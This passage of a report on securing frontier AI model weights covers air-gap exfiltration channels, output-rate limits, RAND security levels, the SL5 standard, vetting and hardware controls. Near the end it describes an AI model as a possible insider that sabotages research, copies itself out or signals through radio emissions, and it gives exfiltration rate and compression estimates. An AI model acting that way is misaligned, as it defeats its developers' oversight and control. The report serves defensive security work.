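These times assume that the channel runs day and night without errors, so a real transfer would likely take longer. Moving the terabyte within a year would require about 250,000 bits a second, or 250 times PowerHammer's best speed. The BitJabber radio channel may come closer, but its receiver would still have to stay in range for months without anyone noticing.

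A storage drive avoids the problem because it carries the whole file at once. If the drive can write 500 megabytes a second, copying the terabyte takes about half an hour, and then someone only has to carry the drive out. An accidental network link is nearly as bad. The technician's forgotten laptop in the earlier example, connected to the internet through a phone at 10 million bits a second, could send out the full weights in just over nine days.

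### Keys compared with weights

From SL2 upwards, RAND asks companies to store weights under encryption of at least 256 bits. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so even the heat channel could transmit it in a day and a half. Side channels can also be quick. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo said that someone who tracks a computer's electricity use can break RSA, a well-known type of encryption, within minutes, and that specialists have known this for well over a decade.

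The key is useless without the encrypted file. But a company might let an encrypted backup leave the site over a fast connection because nobody can read it, and an attacker might then steal the key months later through a channel that seemed too slow to worry about. It is safer to protect an encrypted copy of the weights as strictly as the weights themselves.

Documents fall in between. A one-megabyte description of a model's architecture would take nearly two days at SmartAttack's top speed and a little over two hours at PowerHammer's. An attacker with a receiver in place might manage either transfer.

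Drives, discarded disks and network connections, whether deliberate or accidental, can therefore carry the weights out. Radio, light, sound and heat can in practice leak little more than keys, passwords and short documents. A company with a limited budget should search bags for drives before it pays to shield the machine hall, but for the computers that hold its keys, shielding may need to come first.

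### Limiting what goes out

The defender can use the same calculation to set an output-rate limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. If a site's total output stays below about 32 kilobytes a second, removing one terabyte takes more than a year. The limit doesn't apply to incoming data, so it does not slow the delivery of training data or software.

Most defences target particular methods of attack, but a limit on outgoing data works against any method, provided that it covers every exit. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that AI models produce, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes.

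A longer theft also gives the defender more time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model in which the defender has the same chance *p* of detecting the attack each day. The chance that a theft lasting *T* days succeeds is then (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a three-day theft succeeds 97% of the time, a 93-day theft 39% of the time, and a year-long theft less than 3% of the time. The 1% is only illustrative, and assuming a constant chance probably overstates the defender's odds of detecting a long theft, because an attacker who has gone unnoticed for a month may have found a hiding place that nobody checks.

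A limit that exists only in software fails if the attacker takes over the computer that enforces it. At SL4, RAND therefore recommends setting the limit in hardware, for example with cables that physically cannot carry data faster than the limit, even if an intruder controls every server in the building. Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar recommendation in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research. He would also split the light in the fibre-optic cable between several independent monitors, some built by unusual manufacturing processes, so that one hidden flaw could not compromise them all.

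Hardware limits are hard to add quickly because they have to be part of the building's design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes 43 controls for reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on facilities, hardware and workforce because companies must plan these years ahead.

### RAND's figures, and what weakens them

RAND suggests different limits at different levels. It also advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their file size. A thief might copy only four bits of each weight, for instance. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a quarter of the file might be enough to provide dangerous abilities. The last column of the table applies the tenfold reduction.

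| Level | Suggested limit | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Less than 1% of the weights a year, for staff who run their own code on them | Over 100 years | Over 10 years |
| SL4 | About 5% of the weights a year, over all continuous connections together | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 | 50 GB a month from a completely isolated network, by any means | 20 months | 2 months |

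For a one-terabyte model, the strictest level, SL5, has the loosest limit because its figure is a fixed amount, better suited to models of ten terabytes or more. The SL5 limit covers disks and paper as well as cables. Each device that carries data out may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5, but a company with a one-terabyte model should probably set a lower monthly total. RAND says that the 5% figure at SL4 needs more research.

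RAND's SL3 option appears to contain an error. It gives the example of a server allowed to output 400 kilobytes an hour and describes this as about 100 bits a second. The correct rate is about 111 bytes a second, or nearly 900 bits. The error is harmless here because 400 kilobytes an hour adds up to only about 0.35% of a terabyte in a year, and an engineer who used the wrong figure would set a tighter limit.

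RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One researcher would need more than 80 years to take a terabyte, but all 50 accounts together could take it in 20 months, or the reduced 100 gigabytes in two. An attacker who has broken into the system that manages the accounts might control them all, so the company needs a cap on the total as well as on each person.

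The same problem is worse on a public service. In the comments on Greenblatt's proposal, *preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, on the forum LessWrong, a reader calculated how long it would take to leak a 0.64-terabyte model if 128 bytes of the weights leaked in every customer session. It would take 550 months at ten million sessions a month, or five and a half months at a billion sessions a month.

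A limit also gives less protection the longer the weights need to stay secret. If a model remains dangerous for ten years, a theft that takes three is still worth the attacker's trouble, and a limit that looked safe when the company set it may not delay the theft long enough.

Smaller models pose a more basic problem because they take less time to move out. At 32 kilobytes a second, a 100-gigabyte model gets out in about five weeks. RAND warns that limits on outbound data may stop being workable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities, because the defence depends on the weights being far larger than anything the site needs to send out.

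Compression reduces the safety margin in the same way. Brown and colleagues estimate that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100, cutting the time for a theft from months to days. They start from two bytes per parameter, so a model that already uses one byte would shrink by half as much, a factor of 8 to 50. The terabyte would then shrink to between 20 and 125 gigabytes. Sending it at 32 kilobytes a second would take between one and six and a half weeks instead of a year. With 50-fold compression, PowerHammer would take about five years instead of 250.

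The lower end of that range is better supported than the upper end. Brown and colleagues achieved the 16-fold reduction on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. The estimates of larger reductions rely on signs that big models shrink more easily, and nobody has publicly shown this on a frontier model. Still, RAND's tenfold allowance looks like a minimum. A cautious company would divide the size of its weights by 50 before choosing a limit.

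### The dispute over whether limits work

RAND reports a "heated debate" among its experts about output-rate limits. Some thought the limits were an incredibly useful way to prevent theft, with little burden on legitimate users. Others thought they were ineffective and couldn't be applied without severely harming legitimate use.

Much depends on how much data a site normally sends out compared with the size of its weights. For the imaginary training site described earlier, 32 kilobytes a second is ample for sending out test scores, charts and error reports. A company whose model answers the public needs more. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 5,000 words. Popular chatbots have many millions of users, but at roughly six bytes a word, 32 kilobytes a second would be enough for only about 90,000 average users, and far fewer if they wanted images,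 speech or video.

Greenblatt argued in 2024 that limiting how much data leaves the network could be practical for a company's most capable model. A company that expected a model to generate far more text than it was trained on would usually do better to spend more on training. He concluded that a top model's lifetime output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and might be similar in size. The argument applies less well to cheaper models, which companies train to serve huge numbers of customers.

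Compressing the model's answers would save more. In Greenblatt's scheme, a weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate, runs on both sides of the limited link. It predicts what the strong model will write, so the link only has to carry the differences. He thought this could plausibly bring each token down to 0.1 bits, though he called himself "radically uncertain". *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes a related design in which the most capable models give only very short answers to questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which then writes the full reply. The paper argues that text is generally easier to compress than weights, so compression should help the defender more than the thief. Brown and colleagues' findings make that advantage less certain, because a thief can accept a slightly damaged model.

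Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that limits could cheaply force attackers to defeat the data centre's physical security, for example by carrying the weights out on a drive. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that limits are a useful line of defence. These are informed guesses, since he wrote that he was not a security expert and had spent only about four hours on the post itself.

The size of newer data centres counts against the more optimistic guess. Cankaya and colleagues consider a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. At full capacity, that is about 35 trillion tokens a day, or 35 for every parameter of the example model. Even at Greenblatt's hoped-for 0.1 bits per token, the honest output would be 40 million bits a second, enough for a terabyte in under three days. Few clusters run at full capacity on a single model, and a thief could probably use only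 a small part of the output without spoiling customers' answers. But a company serving the public on this scale could not rely on the limit alone.

Both camps among RAND's experts could therefore be right about different sites. A limit on outgoing data is easy to impose and effective where little has to leave, but weak or burdensome where a model serves users around the world. Either way, it doesn't stop an intruder from using the stolen access to run the model on the company's own machines, which Greenblatt considers less bad than losing the weights but still a serious problem.

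### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

At least one frontier company, Anthropic, has limited how much data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. It introduced these limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, along with more than 100 other new security measures. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls the limits "preliminary" and describes them as one of the company's more experimental controls, while many of the others followed established practice.

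The first benefit was indirect, because limiting outgoing data required Anthropic to find out what was leaving its systems and why, which helped it detect and respond to intrusions. In May 2025, the limits were not yet low enough to make stealing the weights very difficult before someone noticed, but Anthropic expected them to eventually become so, even if an attacker had compromised much else. The account gives no figure for the limit and does not say that hardware enforces it, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation for Anthropic's models.

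The limits are part of a security standard that covers criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and some insiders, but not states that specifically target the company. Anthropic also wrote that it might eventually have to restrict weights to air-gapped networks, and that the limits were a step toward this. That seems right, since a company that has learned to work with little outgoing data has already done part of what an air gap would require.

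### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

A company that cannot keep its output small can try to check what the output contains. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that estimates how likely it is that each token really came from the model. Unlikely tokens may be carrying hidden data. The method also sets an upper bound on how much data a capable attacker could hide in ordinary answers. It does not help if the model, working as intended, reveals its own weights.

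In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues proposed extending such checks to all of a data centre's traffic. They want to verify international agreements on AI, so they distrust the data centre's own operator, who might secretly run forbidden work and smuggle out the results. A thief who had taken control of the cluster would be in much the same position.

The proposal works roughly as follows.

1. Every cable between the cluster and the outside passes through a gateway device.
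2. The device overwrites parts of each message's addressing data that could hide information, and sends messages on at fixed times so that their timing reveals less.
3. It computes a hash, or fingerprint, of the contents. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data.
4. An inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes and demands the data behind them. A separate, secure facility checks that the data match and reruns the computation.

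The inspector can check a random sample instead of every record. If one record in a thousand is false, a sample of 3,200 will include at least one false record about 96% of the time. Splitters in the optical cables let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

Cankaya and colleagues expect the largest remaining leak to be data hidden in the model's answers. Computers often give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so the inspector has to tolerate small differences. Drawing on Rinberg and colleagues' results, they estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could hide within that tolerance, less than 1/200 of what could leak with no check. On their 200,000-GPU cluster, that is still about 40 million bits a second, enough to move the whole terabyte in under three days. This is a worst case in which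 the cluster runs at full capacity and the attacker controls every answer.

Faked breakdowns would leak far less, about 1,000 bits a day. At that rate, leaking the weights would take about 22 million years, but leaking a 256-bit key would take about six hours. The paper gives no final figure for leaks through timing. According to the paper, its countermeasures should reduce these leaks substantially, but trying to block every bit is probably futile.

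Making the model's answers exactly repeatable would remove most of the variation in which data could be hidden. Cankaya and colleagues note that this is already possible under fixed conditions, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in 2026 that does it for a large production model, supposedly with little loss of speed. If repeatability becomes normal, the estimate of 40 million bits a second could fall substantially.

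Nobody has yet built and tested the complete gateway. Its designers think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The design assumes that the monitored cables are the only way out, so physical security has to cover drives, radio signals and power lines.

Late detection is a further weakness of the scheme against theft. It matters less for treaties, because an inspector can still penalize a violation discovered a month later, whereas a company cannot get stolen weights back. To prevent the loss, the company would have to check the answers before they leave, or slow the output enough that the check finishes before the theft does.

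## Which defences stop each route?

Each route across an air gap requires different controls. Some prevent an attack, some detect one in progress, and some limit what the attacker gains.

| Route | Prevent | Detect | Limit the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable media | Block USB ports; allow only the company's own drives; use write-once discs | Scan drives before and after use; raise an alarm when someone connects one; check the transfer log | Use drives too small to hold the weights; destroy them afterwards |
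| People | Vet staff; keep access lists short; require two people for sensitive tasks | Compare door records with system logs; make it easy to report concerns | Let no single person copy or decrypt the weights |
| Suppliers | Buy from approved makers; inspect deliveries; run only software the company has signed | Test in a separate area; compare running software with a reference copy | Use different suppliers for critical devices; leave malware no way to send data out |
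| Accidental links | Remove radios and unused ports; forbid emergency connections | Test for unintended links; inspect equipment | Cap outgoing data in hardware; encrypt the weights |
| Emissions | Ban phones and watches; shield rooms and racks; filter power lines | Search for hidden devices | Keep keys inside protected hardware |

### How a file gets through the transfer station

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) cover systems from unclassified to top secret. Under them, a file that someone carries in goes through roughly these steps.

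1. An employee brings the file to the transfer station and is accountable for the transfer.
2. The station scans the file for malicious software and for active content, meaning parts of a file that run as programs, such as macros in a spreadsheet.
3. If the file fails a check, it goes into quarantine until a reviewer accepts or rejects it.
4. A log records who authorised the transfer, what moved, where it came from and went, when, why and how.
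5. Staff check the log at least once a month. On secret and top-secret systems they check all of it, and on other systems a part.

Scanners recognise known malware much better than they recognise a program written for a single target. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency also discusses converting incoming data from one format to another (GCSB, 2025). Saving a document as plain text, for example, discards any program hidden in it. Conversion doesn't work for software, because the site needs the program itself.

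For files leaving secret and top-secret systems, the Australian Signals Directorate requires a trusted reviewer to approve each export and sign it digitally. Staff then verify the signature and search the text for keywords. A keyword search may find a stray design document, but it won't detect model weights, because a weights file contains only numbers. File size is a better warning sign for weights.

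A data diode can replace the person who carries the file. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the sending side to a sensor on the receiving side, which has no light source and so cannot send anything back. If the diode only lets data in, the isolated network can receive updates and training data, but malware inside cannot use the diode to send anything out. The sender also gets no confirmation, so a computer on the receiving side has to check that the file arrived intact.

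A diode controls only the direction of data flow, so a malicious update can cross it as easily as a good one. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) lists both diodes and content filters among the usual parts of a system that links networks with different levels of trust. A site with one diode facing inward and another facing outward has a two-way connection, so it needs to inspect both streams. The diode itself must also be trustworthy. *ISM-1158*, an Australian government rule, requires diodes between secret networks and any others to complete a high-assurance evaluation.

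No single appliance eliminates the risk, according to *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that the centre recommends a pipeline, or sequence of functions, for organisations that expect a targeted attack with significant consequences. The recommendation applies to companies guarding frontier weights, which can expect such attacks.

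### Issuing, scanning and destroying drives

Portable drives need controls from purchase onwards. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a guide for industrial sites, advises organisations to buy their own drives and treat all others as untrusted. Under the guide, only named people may use the organisation's drives, and only for approved purposes. Staff lock the drives away when they are not in use and label each one with its permitted users, system and purpose.

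The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for media* (2026) add a register of drives, which staff check regularly to find any drives that are missing or unauthorised. Staff also wipe every new drive before first use, in case it came with malware. They encrypt the whole drive, because encrypting individual files can leave readable copies in temporary folders.

NIST recommends scanning a drive before and after use, switching off autorun, and sending an alert whenever anyone connects a drive or copies data. A log of this activity should include the drive's serial number and the user's name. After the agent.btz outbreak, investigators collected thousands of drives without finding the one that started it, and such a log might have narrowed the search.

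Even after scanning, a drive could carry data back out. For transfers between networks, the Australian Signals Directorate strongly encourages write-once media, such as a compact disc that nobody can add to after the first recording. The malware that GoldenJackal used at an embassy could not have saved its description of the isolated computer to such a disc, which would have stopped the attack. If a site has to use rewritable drives, a hardware write-blocker can make them read-only on the receiving computer. The directorate warns that write-blockers can fail, and wants staff to wipe the drive after every transfer even when they use one.

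RAND suggests optical discs for the rare exports from an SL5 network, where each storage device may hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 10 gigabytes, which allows a CD or an ordinary DVD but not a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc.

Wiping a drive does not always remove all its data. Flash memory spreads writes over many blocks to even out wear, so overwriting the drive may miss some of them. The Australian Signals Directorate requires at least two complete overwrites, but even then a secret or top-secret flash drive keeps its classification. Secret magnetic disks also keep their classification after being wiped. Optical discs cannot be wiped, so staff have to destroy them.

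Working memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, and the Australian rules require staff to leave it off for at least ten minutes. The rules make an exception for top-secret memory that has held the same data for a long time, because this can leave lasting physical traces. An accelerator that has served one model for months may fall into this category. It is uncertain whether anyone could recover useful weights from it, but a cautious site would destroy it rather than resell it.

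Drives carried nearly all the known malware that crossed air gaps, so the case for these controls rests on real incidents. Each control interrupts an identifiable step of an attack, but neither agency's guidance measures how many infections the controls prevent.

### Two people for every sensitive task

Insider theft is less likely if nobody may handle the weights alone. In Nevo's example of 50 employees, each 98% certain to be honest, the chance that at least one would steal is about 64%, but the chance that at least two would is about 26%. Cutting the list to ten people lowers the second figure to 1.6%. The two would still have to find each other and get assigned to the same task. NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder, in a note that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* reproduces.

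Like Nevo's, these figures depend on people acting independently, but a recruiter who learns which two people work together may approach both, or one may deceive the other. The second person therefore has to understand the task well enough to notice when something is wrong.

At RAND's SL3, two people must approve any change to sensitive code. At most 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an output-limited connection, and at most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, so an attacker who has taken over several employees' computers cannot propose, approve and apply a change overnight.

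At SL4, neither one person nor two people together can get physical access to the protected machines without further approval, and every entry goes into both a paper visitor book and a digital log. At SL5, nobody works on the system without another trusted person present.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests enforcing two-person approval with cryptography. Each person holds part of a secret, and neither part alone is enough to decrypt the weights. This protects better than a written policy, which a tired or friendly colleague could waive.

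### Vetting and its limits

Vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people off the access list. From SL3 up, RAND asks companies to check every employee's background, and to screen those with access to the weights or sensitive systems every six months. At SL4, people with direct access to the weights come under a programme like the one the US military uses for personnel who handle nuclear weapons. The SL4 programme includes some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

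The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a detailed disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and investigators interview applicants for the top two levels and people who know those applicants. People at the third level must report foreign contacts and accept limits on outside jobs, those at the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those at the fifth also accept restrictions that continue after they leave. Such rules should reveal outside work and travel to China like Linwei Ding's, though he could also have lied about them.

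The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, much less often than RAND recommends. Monitoring continues in between. The disclosure forms would also be a new target, because they would contain much the same personal details as the clearance records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management.

A company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. The standard leaves open whether private vetting is good enough for SL5, and whether privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois allow the necessary monitoring.

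Some evidence suggests that colleagues can help spot insiders who steal data. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study covers only people who were caught, so it can't show how often others go unnoticed. RAND is less sure about integrity tests because it is unclear how well they predict who will misbehave, although at least some kinds deter misconduct.

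### Keeping phones out and signals in

At SL4, RAND bans laptops, phones and USB sticks inside or near the protected setup. In the wider area around the network, employees may get occasional exceptions for phones, but guests may not. The rooms need only simple protection. The machines must not share a room with untrusted equipment, be visible through a window, or have only a thin wall between them and a space that outsiders use.

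SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to top-secret intelligence. The American standard for buildings that hold such material is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* applies relevant parts of it to any room containing equipment that can reach the weights or other protected information over the network.

The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks radio signals and muffles speech. Windows are allowed only where safety law requires them, and they must be shielded and unable to open. Pipes and cables must not leave gaps in the barrier. Special power equipment prevents outsiders from learning anything from the current. People enter through a small lobby with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind a colleague. Wireless equipment, cameras and microphones stay outside.

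The machines that process protected models also sit in shielded racks, which reduce emissions between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power. The racks protect the weights if the room's shielding fails or someone brings a receiver into the room. Their specified range does not cover magnetic fields below 1 kilohertz.

Shielding is easier to test than most controls, because engineers can measure how much signal gets through. The standard does not settle how much shielding an AI site needs, including whether racks need the full 100 decibels and whether the machines with the weights need their own rack, room or building. It also lets the company's own security officer certify the rooms, but leaves open whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

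### Checking suppliers and hardware

At SL4, only approved programs may run on computers with access to the weights, and RAND normally wants a thorough security review before approval. It expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they rely on so many outside packages. The company would have to either put a great deal of work into securing one or build its own. At SL5, all software comes from inside the company or from an exceptionally reliable source, such as a national security agency.

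RAND also recommends a standard called SLSA, under which a supplier documents how it built a program. The documentation helps to show that nobody swapped the program during the build, but not that the source code was free of anything malicious. It leaves out the other packages that the program uses, so the company has to check each one separately.

Hardware is harder to inspect. SL4 requires an audit of the source code on every device, and RAND names GPUs and network cards as particularly large gaps. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* asks companies to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, for example to check that the chips reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. For critical parts, inspectors may also use X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

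Testing a sample of chips works better against a careless counterfeiter than against a spy who has altered a few chips for a particular customer. Suppose a site receives 10,000 accelerators and tests 100 of them, using a test that never misses a tampered chip. If 1% of the chips have been tampered with, the sample will include at least one bad chip about 63% of the time. If there is only one bad chip in the delivery, the chance of catching it is 1%.

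It also can't reveal a weakness that the manufacturer designed into every chip and that looks like normal behaviour, as happened with Crypto AG's cipher machines. The company has to rely on its choice of supplier to avoid such a weakness. The standard calls for a list of suppliers ranked by how critical they are, and for security terms that pass down from each contractor to its subcontractors. It also calls for companies to take part early in the design of accelerators, since nobody can add a missing hardware feature after delivery.

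### Encrypting the weights while the model runs

Encryption protects stored weights, but a processor has to decrypt them to run the model, and anyone who controls the computer may then be able to read them. Confidential computing addresses this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the hardware that the operating system and administrators can't look into.

RAND sets four conditions at SL4.

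1. The TEE creates the key that encrypts the weights, and the key never leaves it.
2. The TEE runs only signed code that auditors have examined in advance.
3. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer.
4. The hardware resists physical attack as well as hacking.

Another useful feature is attestation, in which a chip proves which firmware it is running. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires accelerators to do this, so that the owner of the weights can check the firmware before sending anything confidential.

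Existing products do not meet these requirements. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not protect against physical attack. The standard made the same criticism of commercial products in March 2026, and added that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depended on the computer's main processor for part of their protection. Current products also have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. RAND recommended confidential computing because of an "overwhelming consensus by experts" that it matters, so the recommendation is based more on judgement than on a record of use.

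The tamper-resistant hardware that RAND accepts at SL5 goes further by keeping the weights only inside a device that can run the model and continue its training but cannot output the weights. RAND compares it with the devices that guard the most important keys behind website certificates. Those devices are a precedent, but a key takes up at most a few kilobytes and fits on one chip, whereas a large model is spread over many accelerators that have to exchange data quickly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, still discusses what similar hardware could do, and suggests it for national security sites where TEEs are not secure enough.

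### Four independent layers, then eight

RAND's two highest levels also include measures that apply to the whole organisation.

| Area | SL4 | SL5 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware between the weights and the outside | Special-purpose devices too simple to run arbitrary code | Formal verification, a mathematical proof that the critical parts work as specified |
| Guards | People and digital systems on every route in | Several armed guards at all times |
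| Security staff | About 100 people, at least ten with hands-on experience of state-level attacks | A dedicated team that searches for unknown flaws |
| Outside pressure | Vetting of investors and others with influence | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and staff with sensitive access |
| Independent layers of defence | Four | Eight |

RAND calls a layer independent if the security team believes it would keep the weights safe even after every other layer had failed completely. Testers examine each layer separately and fail the whole system if any layer fails, even if the others would have stopped the attack. SL3 requires two independent layers. Higher levels require more because more capable attackers have more "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about.

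If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each layer, and defeating one does not help with the others, the chance of defeating all *n* layers is 0.1ⁿ. That is 1% for two layers, 0.01% for four, and one in 100 million for eight.

Real layers often share a weakness. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of an event that defeats all of them at once. The total chance of failure is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ⁿ, or about 1.99% with two layers, 1.01% with four and 1.00% with eight. The last four layers barely reduce the risk, so the company would do better to look for the shared weakness.

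That weakness may be a person, such as an administrator who can unlock the encryption keys, change the transfer station's rules and open the doors. A spy who recruits her gets through all three defences. Two firewalls running the same firmware share its flaws, and several alarm systems may rely on one power supply. RAND sets the number of layers but does not list what they should be, so the security team has to judge whether two defences are independent.

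Buying from different suppliers can reduce shared failures. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, on any line that connects two buildings. A flaw in one company's product would then leave the other device working. In its note on this control, NIST warns that variety also adds complexity, which may lead staff to make mistakes.

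RAND's figures of two, four and eight layers are based on expert judgement, as are many of its other thresholds. RAND considers defences specific to AI, such as filters for malicious prompts or answers, less reliable than most of the other measures. It also recommends honeypots, which are decoys such as a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when opened, but notes that many experts think they don't work.

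### The SL5 Task Force's standard

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, has begun to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into a specification. Security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators took part. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a preliminary draft, version 0.1. The group wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is planning for an attack equivalent to the work of 1,000 highly skilled people over years, with a budget of up to $1 billion.

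The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, and adds guidance for AI companies to each control it selects. Its 43 controls fall into ten families, including 11 controls on protecting systems and communications and nine on suppliers. Ten controls on buying and supply chains mainly refer readers to existing NIST guidance. The draft omits many ordinary controls that SL5 would also need.

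The design puts all model development on an isolated network, which may link several buildings, including offices in other cities. Inside this network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them. Researchers can write and try out code in the wider network, but only tested and signed code may run in an enclave.

Each enclave stays within one building and has no direct network connection to another enclave. Enclaves can receive code and respond to requests through controlled connections to the wider network, so they have no air gap in Shirey's sense, although the draft calls them air-gapped. Hardware limits the amount of data that can leave, and larger transfers go on encrypted drives. A company can reduce the traffic by processing results inside the enclave, for example by sending only the model's answer without its written-out reasoning.

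The links between buildings are a weak point because an outsider may be able to reach the cable. Enclave traffic that leaves a secure area must run through hardened or alarmed conduit even when encrypted, whereas government rules require this only for unencrypted traffic. The Task Force is still unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states.

The standard also treats an AI model as a possible insider. A model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, or that an attacker has manipulated, might sabotage research or try to copy itself out of the network. The standard is mainly meant for companies where AI systems carry out much of the research. The risk is greater there because the model does the work of a trusted employee.

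Many of the controls would also work against such a model. It could not run unsigned code in the enclave, and the hardware cap would apply to it as it does to a human thief. Experiments written by AI models run with few privileges in confined environments in the wider network. The draft mentions that an advanced model might be able to signal through a computer's radio emissions, and the shielded racks would help against that. Background checks and interviews have no obvious equivalent for a model. Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for this threat, though later versions probably will.

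An attacker may also target the model itself, planting text in training data or code comments that makes the model misbehave when it reads that text. Under the standard, all outside data stays in a physically separate staging area until automatic screening clears it, and people review what the screening flags. By the standard's own account, the best available screening is not good enough against a sophisticated attacker, so this control depends on research that has not yet succeeded.

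### A software update enters the isolated site

Suppose the imaginary training site needs to update the software that spreads training over many machines, because the current version has a serious security flaw. If the site combines the controls above, it could handle the update as follows.

1. **Request.** An engineer names the exact version and the reason for the update. A second person approves the request, and both names go into the transfer log.
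2. **Download.** Staff fetch the file on a connected computer that has no email and no other use. They check the supplier's digital signature, which would reveal a copy that someone had altered on the way.
3. **Screening.** The file moves to a separate staging area, where scanners look for known malware and for text intended to manipulate AI models. If anything looks suspicious, the file goes into quarantine until a reviewer has examined it.
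4. **Trial.** Testers install the update on a spare machine and watch for unexpected behaviour, such as an attempt to contact the internet. Reviewers read the changes to the source code and look up any new packages.
5. **Approval.** Two people authorise the transfer, and the company adds its own signature.
6. **Crossing.** Staff record the file on a write-once disc and carry it over, or send it through an inward-facing diode.
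7. **Arrival.** A computer inside verifies the company's signature, which shows that the file is the one the reviewers approved. Staff then destroy the disc, which has carried nothing out.
8. **Wider network.** The update runs on a few machines without access to the weights.
9. **Enclave.** After further tests, the company signs the update for use with the weights. The machines there refuse any version without this signature.
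10. **Follow-up.** Staff compare the installed software with the reference copy and review the month's transfer log.

RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates leaves little time for the trial and the source-code review. If a malicious update came from the supplier itself, as in the SolarWinds attack, its signature would be valid and the scanners would probably find nothing.

The SolarWinds malware also stayed inactive for about two weeks, so it would have done nothing suspicious during a trial of a few days. Testers could set the machine's clock forward, which might activate such a program. Otherwise, the site would depend on a reviewer noticing a few malicious lines in a large body of code.

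If the reviewer missed them, the malicious program would carry the company's signature when it reached the weights. It could still damage the training run, but it would have no connection for receiving commands. To steal the weights, it would have to get them past the cap on outgoing data and the people who approve each export.

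## Can an AI company work behind an air gap?

A company could put much of its work behind an air gap, but not the service it sells to the public. RAND distinguishes five settings where a company must protect a model: training, research, use by its own staff, public service over the internet, and copies run by other organisations. Only the public service inherently needs the internet. The other four could run on isolated networks if people accepted slower and less convenient work.

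### What isolation would disrupt

Customers expect a model to answer at any hour, and RAND accepts that this limits how far a company can isolate it. In 2024 RAND also believed that off-the-shelf products and standard industry methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The copies of the weights used to serve paying customers are therefore among the hardest to protect.

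Researchers would work more slowly. Today a researcher can type a few lines of code, look at the result and try something else. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* bans this inside a Weight Enclave, so researchers who need direct access to the weights must wait for their code to be tested and signed. The delay would especially hamper mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour, because each finding tends to suggest what to look at next.

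They would also have to work in hardened rooms, since the draft allows no access to the isolated network from anywhere else. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may enter these rooms unescorted. Everyone else needs a constant escort who holds that clearance. A company would have to clear most of its researchers to that level or employ many escorts.

Outside software also causes delays, as the ten-step update in the previous section suggests. Training may be even harder to isolate if the company spreads it over several data centres, for instance because no single site has enough electricity.

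### Isolated training with a connected service

As a compromise, RAND's SL5 isolates the weights "except for production use". The company trains and stores its models on an isolated network, then exports a copy of each finished model to the machines that serve customers.

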